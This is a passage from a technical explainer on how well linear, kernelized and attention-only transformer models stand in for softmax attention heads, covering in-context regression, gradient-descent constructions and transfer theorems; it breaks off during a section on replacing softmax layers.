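# Linear, kernelized and attention-only models as stand-ins for softmax attention heads

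## What a softmax head computes and what each simplification removes

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. Their distinctive operation is attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, using weights computed by a function called softmax.

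Softmax attention is awkward to analyse because every weight depends on every token the head can attend to. People who want to prove theorems about transformers, or trace step by step how one produces an output, have often worked on simpler models, either heads without the softmax or whole transformers that keep the softmax but lack other parts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) describes a large body of theory that uses linear attention as a proxy, and notes that softmax attention does clearly better in practice. Whether a result about a simpler model holds for the softmax heads of a real language model depends largely on which part the simplification removed.

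### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then reads the vector at a position, computes an update, and adds it to the same vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a number, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

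Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP acts on each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. The MLP multiplies a position's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original dimension. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Most models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales a position's vector to a fixed magnitude just before it enters a layer.

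### The softmax head

Consider one head at the n-th position of a text, and call the residual-stream vectors up to that point x₁, …, xₙ. The head multiplies the current vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q = W_Q xₙ. It multiplies every vector xⱼ, the current one included, by two further matrices to get a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. Training sets all these matrices. The query and the keys serve to compute the weights, and the values carry the content:

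score: sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √D

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output: o = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

Here q·kⱼ is a dot product and D is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by √D only keeps the scores moderate, and many papers leave it out. A last matrix, W_O, maps o back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. Causal masking excludes positions after n, since they hold the tokens that the model has to predict.

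The head's output depends on these matrices only through two products. Apart from the √D, the score is xₙᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ, and token j contributes aⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ to the stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore study the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head attends, separately from the OV matrix W_O W_V, which determines what it writes. The only nonlinear step is computing the attention weights aⱼ, so if one records them on some text and holds them fixed, the output is linear in the vectors xⱼ.

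### Linear and kernelized heads

Linear attention uses the dot products themselves as weights, either raw or divided by the number of tokens:

raw: o = Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ

normalised: o = (1/n) Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the normalised form, which replaces the softmax with a mean. The weights can then be negative and need not add up to one.

Kernelized attention lies between the two. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) treats the softmax head as one case of a general method that weights each value by a non-negative similarity function, or kernel, sim(q, kⱼ), and divides by the sum of the similarities. Softmax attention uses sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√D). Sun and colleagues point out that the general method is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical technique older than transformers that predicts a new point's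 label by averaging known labels, with more weight on similar points.

A kernel becomes cheap to compute if it has a short feature map φ, a function from vectors to vectors such that sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k). The head is then

o = Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)

Katharopoulos and colleagues chose the entrywise map elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive x and eˣ for negative x, so every weight is positive. They called the result linear attention too, as does much of the literature on efficient models. Unlike the raw linear head, this head still divides by the sum of its weights, so we call it kernelized attention to distinguish the two.

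The exponential kernel also has a feature map, but an infinitely long one, which random features can approximate at finite length. The exponential of a dot product s is the sum 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, and sᵐ is itself a dot product between longer vectors, whose Dᵐ entries are all the products of m entries of the original vector. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use this expansion to show that linear attention is the m = 1 term of softmax attention. They call it a first-order approximation, but a full first-order expansion also includes the constant 1, which contributes the unweighted sum of all the values.

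With the constant restored, the approximation is good when a head's scores lie close together and bad when they lie far apart. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two small Google language models, Gemma 2B and 7B, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. At the average gap, the top token gets about 300 times the weight of the bottom one, and a first-order expansion is already a poor approximation. In the 7B model, the gap ranged from 0.09, where the head computes nearly a plain average and the expansion would work well, to 32.74, where it would be useless.

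### A linear head as a recurrent network

In a raw linear head the same query appears in every term of the sum, so one can take it outside:

Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Sₙ q

Each vⱼkⱼᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that holds every product of an entry of the value with an entry of the key. The matrix Sₙ does not involve the query, and it changes by one term per token:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + vₙkₙᵀ

This is a recurrent neural network, the older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, here the single matrix S. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived this form for kernelized heads, where φ(k) and φ(q) replace k and q. These heads also carry a second running state, zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + φ(kₙ), which is used to compute the denominator φ(q)·zₙ.

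The same step fails for softmax because exp(q·kⱼ) combines each key with the query before the sum. Mongaras and Larson show that the numerator of a softmax head has a recurrent form, but with infinitely many states, one for each power m of q·kⱼ, each with Dᵐ rows. In practice a softmax head keeps every past key and value, and its computation for a text of N tokens grows as N², compared with N for a linear head. Katharopoulos and colleagues wanted to reduce this computation, and reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Some deployed language models now contain linear heads for the same reason.

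The size of the matrix S limits what a linear head can store. If D is 64 and the values also have 64 dimensions, S has 4,096 entries, however long the text is. If the keys are orthogonal unit vectors, S kⱼ = vⱼ, so S works as a perfect lookup table. But a 64-dimensional space can contain at most 64 such keys. With more tokens than that, some keys cannot be orthogonal to each other, and the readout for one token mixes in the values of others.

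### Three tokens, with the scores doubled

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and −1. The table gives the weights of a softmax head and a normalised linear head before and after every score doubles.

| Token | Score | Softmax weight | Linear weight | Doubled score | Softmax weight | Linear weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 4 | 0.879 | 1.333 |
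| B | 1 | 0.259 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.667 |
| C | −1 | 0.035 | −0.333 | −2 | 0.002 | −0.667 |
| Sum | | 1 | 0.667 | | 1 | 1.333 |

With the original scores, the two heads weight A and B in similar proportions. They differ on C, which gets almost no weight in the softmax head and a negative weight in the linear head. Doubling the scores increases the difference between the heads. In the softmax head, the ratio of A's weight to B's rises from 2.7 to 7.4, so the output moves towards A's value. In the linear head, the ratio stays at 2, and the output keeps its direction and doubles in length.

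If we return to the original scores and raise only C's, from −1 to 3, A's weight in the softmax head falls from 0.705 to 0.245. In the linear head, it stays at 0.667.

Doubling a query can also leave a kernelized head's weights unchanged. In *Bridging the Divide*, Han, Pu and colleagues (2024) show that with a ReLU feature map, queries that differ only in length get identical weights, because the length cancels in the division. They prove that two different softmax queries always get different weights, provided the keys vary enough. They also counted how often different queries got nearly identical weights in DeiT-T, a small image classifier. Many images produced more than 32 such cases each with kernelized heads, while almost none produced any with softmax heads. Forcing similar confusions on softmax heads lowered accuracy modestly, from 72.2% to 70.6%, or to 69.9% with a harsher version.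 The raw linear head does not have this problem, because a longer query gives it a longer output.

### What each removal costs and what it buys

Without the exponential, a head loses sharp selection, the ability to put nearly all its weight on a token whose score leads by a few points. Sun and colleagues compared heads in an image classifier that cuts each picture into 196 patches. Softmax heads reached 76.5% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, normalised linear heads 73.0%, and the kernelized heads of Katharopoulos and colleagues 73.2%. Mongaras and Larson tested the exponential more directly, in language models of about 300 million parameters, by replacing it and the denominator separately. Replacing the exponential with a ReLU feature map made next-token prediction clearly worse, whatever they did with the denominator. When they instead approximated the exponential with its power series,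 the models improved with each added term, and by the tenth power the difference from softmax was negligible.

Veličković and colleagues prove that softmax attention also has a limit: if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. No weight can exceed exp(gap)/n, where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. For the average gap in Gemma 2B and 4,000 tokens, this maximum is about 7%, so only heads with much wider gaps can concentrate their attention on one token in a text of that length.

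Dropping the exponential makes a head easier to analyze mathematically. The output of a raw linear head is a polynomial of degree three in the vectors xⱼ (one factor each from query, key and value), so its average over random prompts depends only on moments of the token distribution, such as means and covariances. Theorists can then solve the training dynamics exactly in some settings and show, for example, that linear heads can carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt.

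Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one, which keeps the output within the range that the values span. It also means that raising one token's weight lowers the others, as the change to C's score showed. Without the division, each earlier token adds a term that no other earlier token affects, so one can study tokens one at a time. Results from Mongaras and Larson suggest that trained models need the division less than one might think. They kept the exponential but divided by the length of the output vector instead of the sum, so the weights no longer added up to one. The loss (the error in predicting the next token) stayed close to that of ordinary softmax. Dividing by the number of tokens also gave similar loss, though training became unstable. The results were similar for longer texts and for models of about 2 billion parameters, although they cut some of these runs short. Loss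 is a coarse test, however, and heads in the altered models may compute their outputs differently.

Attention-only transformers keep both the exponential and the division but remove the MLPs, and with them the nonlinear features that a model computes at each position, such as a number that is positive only when two conditions both hold. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work. Without MLPs, the path from the input tokens to the logits is linear if the attention weights are held fixed. A one-layer model with 12 heads is then a sum of 13 terms, one for the direct route from token to logits and one for each head, and one can inspect each term separately. Inspection is still laborious, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the expanded OV matrix of a single head has 2.5 billion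 entries. A two-layer model also has paths through one head and then another, which show how heads work together.

Removing layer normalisation makes a head's scores and output depend on the lengths of the vectors it reads. Doubling every vector in the residual stream then makes every score four times as large and the output of a raw linear head eight times as large. With layer normalisation, the heads would read the same vectors as before. Elhage and colleagues rated this omission superficial because one can merge layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices "up to a variable scaling". However, that scaling differs from position to position and depends on everything the earlier layers wrote there. Layer normalisation also affects how heads become sharp. Veličković and colleagues bound the gap between scores by the lengths of the vectors times the largest stretch that W_Q and W_K can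 apply, so if the lengths are fixed, a wide gap requires large matrices. The benefit of removing layer normalisation is that each layer reads the stream exactly linearly, so the contributions of earlier layers to a later one add.

### Three kinds of transfer

A finding about a stand-in can also hold for a softmax model's outputs, mechanism or training, but evidence that it holds for one of these is not evidence that it holds for the others.

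Transfer of outputs means that both models give the same answers to the same inputs, or do equally well on a task. It is the easiest kind of transfer to check but also the easiest to overrate, because the models may disagree on inputs that nobody tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a test on transformers for balanced brackets and code completion, which were simplified after training by compressing or clustering their internal vectors. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on data that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better than the original.

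Transfer of mechanism requires the stand-in to follow the same intermediate steps as the original. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a clear case where this fails in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small one-layer networks to add two numbers and take the remainder on division by 59. One kind had ordinary attention and the other had constant attention weights, the crudest stand-in; both had a ReLU layer. Both usually arranged the numbers around a circle. The networks with ordinary attention then added the two angles, as on a clock face, which requires multiplying one vector's entries by the other's. Attention can do this multiplication. With constant attention, the networks could only average the two vectors, so they worked out the answer from where the midpoint fell inside the circle. This step requires absolute values, which ReLU can compute.

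The logit for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle in the averaging procedure, but not in the angle-adding procedure. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the averaging formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, against about 75% for the angle-adding formula. Someone who had studied only that network would have been wrong about how the softmax attention network works. The type of attention does not fully determine the procedure either, since networks between the two types switch abruptly from one procedure to the other as their width and attention strength vary.

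The same gap worries people who use simplified models to check real ones for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of searching for circuits that produce deception. If researchers find none in the simplified model, the real model, or even the simplified one, could still contain some.

Transfer of training means that the two models pass through the same stages as they learn and end at the same solution. A proof that suitable weights exist does not establish this, since training may never reach them. Boursier and Boyer prove such a transfer for one softmax layer. The core of their argument is a comparison of the two heads when the prompt tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Γ. Weighting this Gaussian by exp(u·x) moves its mean to Γu without changing its shape. A softmax head applies this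 weighting with u = W_Kᵀq (leaving out the √D), so on an infinitely long prompt its output is W_V Γ W_Kᵀ q. The normalised linear head gives the same output, because it averages W_V xⱼ xⱼᵀ W_Kᵀ q over the tokens and the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ is Γ.

Boursier and Boyer then bound the difference between a long prompt and an infinite one, both for the output and for the gradients that drive training. Because the gradients are close, the softmax head ends training with an error at most slightly above that of the infinite-prompt head, and the excess vanishes as prompts grow. Earlier results on how linear heads learn regression from examples therefore also apply to softmax heads when prompts are long enough. The required length depends on the head, because the bound shrinks as a power of the prompt length and that power depends on the head's matrices. Heavy-tailed exponentials also make the estimates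 hard to control. The analysis assumes that tokens are independent and Gaussian, and the tokens of actual text are neither.

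## In-context linear regression: gradient descent in linear and softmax heads

The theory of linear heads is most complete for in-context linear regression. Each prompt lists examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) whose labels follow a linear rule y = Wx, and ends with an unlabeled input x. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so a model with fixed weights has to infer it from the examples. Language models also learn tasks from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and linear regression is about the simplest version of it. Statisticians know which algorithms solve this task and how well, so researchers can compare a trained head's predictions with each algorithm's.

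### One linear head, one gradient step

A standard way to fit W is to start from a guess W₀ and reduce the squared error

L(W) = (1/2n) Σⱼ ‖Wxⱼ − yⱼ‖²

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves W a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. With step size η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/n) Σⱼ (W₀xⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼᵀ

If W₀ = 0, the prediction for the new input after this step is

ΔW x = (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·x)

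This is also the output of a linear head whose scores are xⱼ·x and whose values are the labels. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how to choose a head's matrices to produce this output. They put each example into a single token (xⱼ, yⱼ) and the new input into a token (x, 0). With W₀ = 0, the key and query matrices select the input part of a token, the value matrix selects the label, and the output matrix multiplies by η/n and writes the result into the empty label slot. The new token's label is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. In the recurrent form of a linear head, the running matrix Sₙ is then ΔW, apart from the factor η/n.

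Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. With step size 0.4, the linear head outputs (0.4/2)·(2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 6. With step size 0.2 it outputs only 3, but further layers can continue the descent because the construction also updates the examples. Each label yⱼ becomes yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ, the error that remains after the first step, and the next layer takes a gradient step on these errors. With step size 0.2, the predictions after one, two and three layers are 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

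The step size 0.4 suits this context because it is the reciprocal of the average squared input, 2.5. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same head outputs 12.

To see whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on freshly generated tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs and no noise in the labels. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Doubling the QK product and halving the OV product leaves a linear head's output unchanged, so they corrected for this rescaling before comparing the trained weights with the constructed ones. Weights interpolated between the two gave the same loss as either. For one linear layer, there is thus evidence that the mechanism matches as well as the outputs.

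### What training provably finds in linear heads

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves a matching theorem. When the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the linear layer with the lowest possible training loss performs exactly one gradient step. When some directions of the input vary more than others, the best layer performs a preconditioned step, in which a matrix replaces the single step size.

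Their theorem describes the minimum but leaves open whether training reaches it. The loss is not convex, so training could get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2024) that gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, reaches the global minimum from suitable starting weights. Boursier and Boyer restate this minimum for very long prompts. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the QK matrix tends to cΣ⁻¹ on the input part of the tokens, for some constant c, and the OV matrix outputs the label divided by c. For a rule y = w·x, the average of yⱼxⱼ over a long prompt is Σw. The head multiplies this by Σ⁻¹ and takes the dot product with x, which gives w·x.

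So the trained head infers w from the prompt but stores Σ⁻¹ in its weights. Inputs with twice the variance would double every prediction, much as the context (1, 2), (3, 6) did above. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that the trained layer still predicts well when the prompt follows a new rule, but not when its inputs follow a new distribution. Least squares estimates the covariance from the prompt, so it would work in both cases.

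These proofs also make a simplification unrelated to softmax by training the product W_KᵀW_Q as a single matrix, whereas real models train the two factors separately. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe, 2025) compares the two approaches. With the merged matrix, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops once, abruptly. With separate matrices, there are exponentially many points where training can stall, and the loss falls in a series of plateaus and drops as the head learns to use the principal directions of the inputs one after another. Both versions can represent the same functions, so a study of the final outputs could miss this difference. Anyone who uses linear heads to explain sudden jumps in a real model's training needs the version with separate matrices.

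Ahn and colleagues made a broader case for the stand-in in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need* (2024). They wanted to understand why transformers are hard to train, and why the Adam optimiser works so much better on them than plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained shallow linear-attention models on regression tasks, several peculiarities of transformer training reappeared, including Adam's advantage and heavy-tailed gradient noise. These models are small enough to analyse, so they are a reasonable place to look for the causes. However, the resemblance is in how the models train, not in what they compute.

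### The same task with softmax heads

Consider a softmax head that uses the scores x·xⱼ to average the labels of the same two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). For the new input 3, the scores are 3 and 6, the weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and the output is about 3.9. The output is always a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it cannot exceed 4 for any query. Multiplying it by 1.54 would give the right answer, 6, for the input 3, but not for other inputs. For the input 1, the head would then output 5.3, where the right answer is 2.

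Two softmax heads together do much better. One head uses the scores 0.1·x·xⱼ and the other uses −0.1·x·xⱼ, and the model adds their outputs with weights +20 and −20. For the input 3, the heads average the labels to 3.149 and 2.851, and 20 times the difference is 5.96. The table compares this pair with other choices of the score scale γ and the output weight μ.

| Model | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 30 |
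| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Linear head, step 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| One softmax head, γ = 1, μ = 1 | 3.46 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Softmax pair, γ = ±1, μ = ±2 | 1.85 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| Softmax pair, γ = ±0.1, μ = ±20 | 2.00 | 5.96 | 36.2 |
| Softmax pair, γ = ±0.01, μ = ±200 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 59.6 |

The pair works because the exponential of a small score s is nearly 1 + s. After division by the sum, the weight on example j is about (1 + sⱼ − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average score. A head with scores γ x·xⱼ therefore outputs approximately

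ȳ + (γ/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)·x

where ȳ and x̄ are the averages of the labels and inputs in the prompt. The opposite head has a minus sign before the second term. Subtracting one from the other cancels ȳ, and multiplying by μ leaves

(2μγ/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)·x

This is a gradient step of size 2μγ on inputs with x̄ subtracted. In the example, 2μγ is 4 and the centred inputs are −0.5 and 0.5, so the result is 4·½·(−1 + 2)·3 = 6.

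Because of the centring, the pair computes a different function from the linear head, even though both give about 6 here. Adding 10 to both labels changes the rule to y = 2x + 10 and the right answer to 16. The linear head then outputs 24, while the pair still outputs 5.96 because the extra 10 raises both averages equally and cancels. The two functions agree on prompts whose inputs average zero.

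### Positive and negative heads in trained models

Training finds such pairs without the designer specifying them. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models from random weights on prompts of 40 examples, with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy labels. In every model, each head learned to score examples by a multiple of x·xⱼ and to pass on a multiple of their labels. A score scale and an output weight therefore describe each head, and these two numbers always had the same sign.

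The one-head model learned a score scale of about 0.52 and an output weight of 1.42. In the two-head model, one head became positive and the other negative, with score scales near ±0.13 and output weights near ±3.5. In the four-head model, one head was positive, two negative heads together played the opposite role, and one did nothing. This model computed nearly the same function as the two-head model. He and colleagues call this function debiased gradient descent because it subtracts the average input. The two-head model's effective step size 2μγ is 0.887, and their theory gives an optimum of 0.879 for these settings.

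Their analysis of training explains both features of the pair. Each head's output contains ȳ times its output weight. The average label says nothing about the new input in this task, so training pushes the sum of the output weights towards zero, which requires heads of both signs. The small score scale has to do with sampling noise. In an approximate formula that He and colleagues derive for the loss, noise from the limited number of examples adds

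(1 + σ²) η² k d / n

to the error, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, η the effective step size and d the input dimension. The factor k depends on the heads. It is exp(dγ²)/(dγ²) for a single head, which cannot fall below e ≈ 2.72, and sinh(dγ²)/(dγ²) for a pair, which approaches 1 as γ shrinks. For their settings and the best step size, the formula gives an error of 0.37 for one head and 0.22 for a pair, of which 0.1 is label noise that no model can remove. Their proof that ever smaller scores are optimal applies to this approximate loss and assumes that all active heads have the same score scale. In practice the scale stops shrinking at a point that depends on the learning rate and other details of training.

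A model with softmax heads can carry out much the same algorithm as a linear head, but it splits the computation between two heads. Someone who examined only the positive head would see a blurred average of the labels, and would need to consider both heads together to find the gradient step.

The exponential isn't necessary here. He and colleagues replaced it with 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² or 1 + tanh(x), kept the division by the sum, and trained two-head models again. Each model developed a positive and a negative head, and the models' effective step sizes ranged from 0.88 to 1.01. All these functions are approximately linear near zero, where the trained heads operate.

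The best possible predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks its estimates to allow for noise. Both the pair and the linear head have higher error. He et al. give an upper bound on the debiased step's error relative to that of ridge regression when the prompt length and the dimension grow in proportion. At the noise level and the ratio of these two quantities used in their experiments, the bound is about twice the error of ridge regression.

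### Imitating any linear layer

The construction also works beyond regression. He and colleagues replace each head in a layer of linear heads with two softmax heads that use the same matrices. One multiplies its scores by γ and its output by 1/(2γ), and the other uses −γ and −1/(2γ). As γ shrinks, the new layer's output approaches the original layer's output divided by the number of tokens, minus a correction that depends on the average token and is zero when that average is zero.

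Because softmax heads can imitate linear heads in this way, twice as many softmax heads can approximate any function that linear heads can compute on tokens that average zero. But a proof that linear heads cannot do something doesn't show that softmax heads cannot do it, because softmax heads with large scores can select single tokens.

The imitation needs precise arithmetic. At γ = 0.01, the two heads in the example average the labels to 3.015 and 2.985, and the model multiplies the difference by 200. Rounding either average to two decimals can change the answer by up to 1. A theorem that lets γ go to zero assumes exact arithmetic, but these rounding errors might matter in a language model running at low numerical precision.

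Softmax heads handle changes in prompt length better than linear heads. He and colleagues trained linear and softmax models on 40 examples and tested them on 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling as the prompts grew, but the linear model's error began to rise beyond 40 examples. They attribute this failure to the factor 1/n, which the linear model builds into its weights using the training length. In the small example, listing both examples twice doubles the output of a raw linear head from 6 to 12 and leaves the softmax pair at 5.96. A linear head that divides by the actual number of examples would also stay at 6, so He and colleagues' result is better evidence for dividing by something that grows with the prompt than for using the exponential.

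### Gaussian tokens and infinite prompts

Softmax heads are nearly linear when the scores are small, whatever the tokens are. They are linear even with large scores if the tokens are Gaussian and the prompt is long enough. The first section showed this for mean-zero tokens by reweighting the Gaussian, and a short calculation with the Gaussian's moment generating function extends the result to any mean.

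Let z be the query token, let z′ be a random token from the prompt, and write Q, K and V for the head's query, key and value matrices. The score of z′ is a·z′, where a = KᵀQz. On an infinitely long prompt, sums over tokens become expectations, so the head outputs

V · E[exp(a·z′) z′] / E[exp(a·z′)]

The denominator is the moment generating function M(a) of the token distribution, and the numerator is its gradient. Their ratio is the gradient of log M(a). For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ,

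log M(a) = a·m + ½ aᵀΓa

The gradient of this is m + Γa, so the head's output is exactly

Vm + VΓKᵀQz

Boursier and Boyer take this formula from earlier work by Castin and colleagues. The formula also explains the debiased step. A normalised linear head on the same prompt would output V(Γ + mmᵀ)KᵀQz, which uses the second moment of the tokens, whereas softmax uses their covariance. Two softmax heads with opposite scores cancel the term Vm and keep the covariance term, as in the example above.

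For tokens that are not Gaussian, log M(a) has further terms, which involve skewness and higher cumulants. The first two terms of the gradient are still m + Γa, so a head with small scores is approximately linear for any token distribution with these moments. For Gaussian tokens the further terms are all zero, so the head is linear for scores of any size.

The formula is consistent with the earlier example of a head that could never output more than 4, because that head had only two examples to average. An infinitely long Gaussian prompt contains examples with arbitrarily large labels, and the exponential weighting can pick them out. The prompt length needed grows rapidly with the spread of the scores. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the head's average over n tokens is about as noisy as a plain average over n·exp(−s²) tokens, by a standard estimate from importance sampling.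 A prompt of 4,000 tokens is then equivalent to about 1,500 tokens at s = 1, 73 at s = 2 and less than one at s = 3. The same exponential appears in the formula of He and colleagues, where a single head is best at a score spread of about 1, which introduces the factor e.

### What the transfer theorem guarantees

Boursier and Boyer prove a bound for prompts of finite length. The tokens must be independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and be sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation σ, here at least 1. The query is a separate independent draw. The expected squared difference between the head's output on n tokens and on infinitely many is then at most

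c₁ σ⁶ ln(n) / n^(c₂/σ²)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the head's matrices. A similar bound holds for the gradients. The tokens need not be Gaussian for either, since Gaussianity only enters when one wants the infinite-prompt head to be linear.

The guarantee is numerically very weak. The proof gives an exponent equal to the smaller of 1/3 and 1/(192σ²‖U‖²), where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which the QK matrix can stretch a vector. If σ‖U‖ is below 1/8, the exponent is 1/3. If σ‖U‖ is 1, the exponent is 1/192, and because of the logarithm the bound does not begin to fall until n exceeds e¹⁹² (about 2 × 10⁸³). Boursier and Boyer studied the limiting behaviour and did not try to make the estimates sharp, so the bound is little evidence of how fast real heads converge. However, one cannot use the theorem to certify that a particular prompt is long enough.

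Their result about the error after training also requires a smooth loss and an infinite-prompt model whose weights stay bounded. The softmax head's weights come close to the infinite-prompt solution at a suitably chosen stopping time, but the theorem does not guarantee that they converge for a fixed prompt length.

To apply this to regression, Boursier and Boyer rely on the proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, so they also assume small, specially structured starting weights and a merged key and query matrix. For Gaussian inputs with an invertible covariance, they conclude that a softmax head trained on long enough prompts comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error. The gradient bounds also hold for separate key and query matrices, but the regression theorem does not cover the sequence of plateaus that Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe found with separate matrices. Chen and colleagues had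 earlier analyzed softmax heads directly and obtained explicit rates, but only for inputs that vary equally in all directions.

In their experiments, they trained one linear and one softmax head on five-dimensional regression with noisy labels, using ordinary random starting weights, separate matrices and prompts of up to 1,000 examples. With identical weights, the two heads' outputs and gradients grew closer as prompts got longer. When both heads were trained on the same data in the same order, their weights also stayed closer together on longer prompts. With correlated inputs, the results were similar but more erratic, and errors fell more slowly with prompt length.

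The linear head had the lower error at every prompt length, by a margin that shrank as the prompts grew. This appears to be the reverse of what He and colleagues reported because the two teams asked different questions. Boursier and Boyer trained and tested at the same length, so the linear head's factor 1/n was always correct. Their softmax model also had only one head. By the formula of He and colleagues, a single softmax head has at least e times the sampling noise of a linear head at the same step size. The noise vanishes as n grows, which would produce a shrinking margin like this one. The softmax model trained more reliably, whereas some runs of the linear model failed and Boursier and Boyer had to restart them from other random weights.

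### How far text is from independent Gaussian tokens

Text violates both assumptions. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer come from a finite list. However long the prompt, a softmax head in that layer cannot output anything outside the range of the corresponding values. Suppose tokens are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then log M(a) = log cosh(a), and the infinite-prompt output is tanh(a), which levels off at 1. Gaussian tokens with the same mean and variance give the output a, which has no upper limit. The two outputs nearly agree for small scores but differ noticeably by about a = 1, where tanh(a) is 0.76. In later layers, each vector also carries information from its context, so the vectors no longer come from a short list, but nothing makes their distribution Gaussian.

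Dependence between tokens is the more serious problem. If the tokens in a prompt are independent draws, their order is irrelevant and no single token matters once the prompt is long. But in text, the right continuation may depend on one name several hundred words back. A head that retrieves the name has to put most of its attention weight on one position, so a theorem about averages over a distribution does not describe it.

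Score sizes are less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least in typical heads. In the Gemma models that Veličković and colleagues measured, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 5.7 over some 4,000 tokens. The highest and lowest of 4,000 Gaussian draws lie about seven standard deviations apart, so Gaussian scores with this gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. A softmax head on a Gaussian prompt would then be close to its linear limit. The widest gap, 32.7, would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.5, and 4,000 tokens would be far too few to approach that limit. However, these conversions assume that the scores are Gaussian, which is in doubt. A gap of 5.7 could also come from one token that scores well above thousands of nearly equal ones, in which case the head would be selecting that token. Distinguishing these cases would require the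 whole distribution of scores in each head.

### Replacing softmax layers one at a time

A more direct check is to replace a softmax attention layer in a trained model with a linear one and measure how much worse the model gets. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, using complete transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation. A mesa-optimizer is an optimisation procedure that a network acquires through training.

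Their models predicted the next state of simulated linear systems. Each token was a state vector sₜ, and the next state depended on it through a matrix that the model had to infer from the sequence. This is regression again, with each state as an input and the next state as its label, but the input and label are now in different tokens. They used distillation to replace one softmax attention layer. They recorded its outputs on training sequences, trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them, and inserted the linear layer into the otherwise unchanged model.

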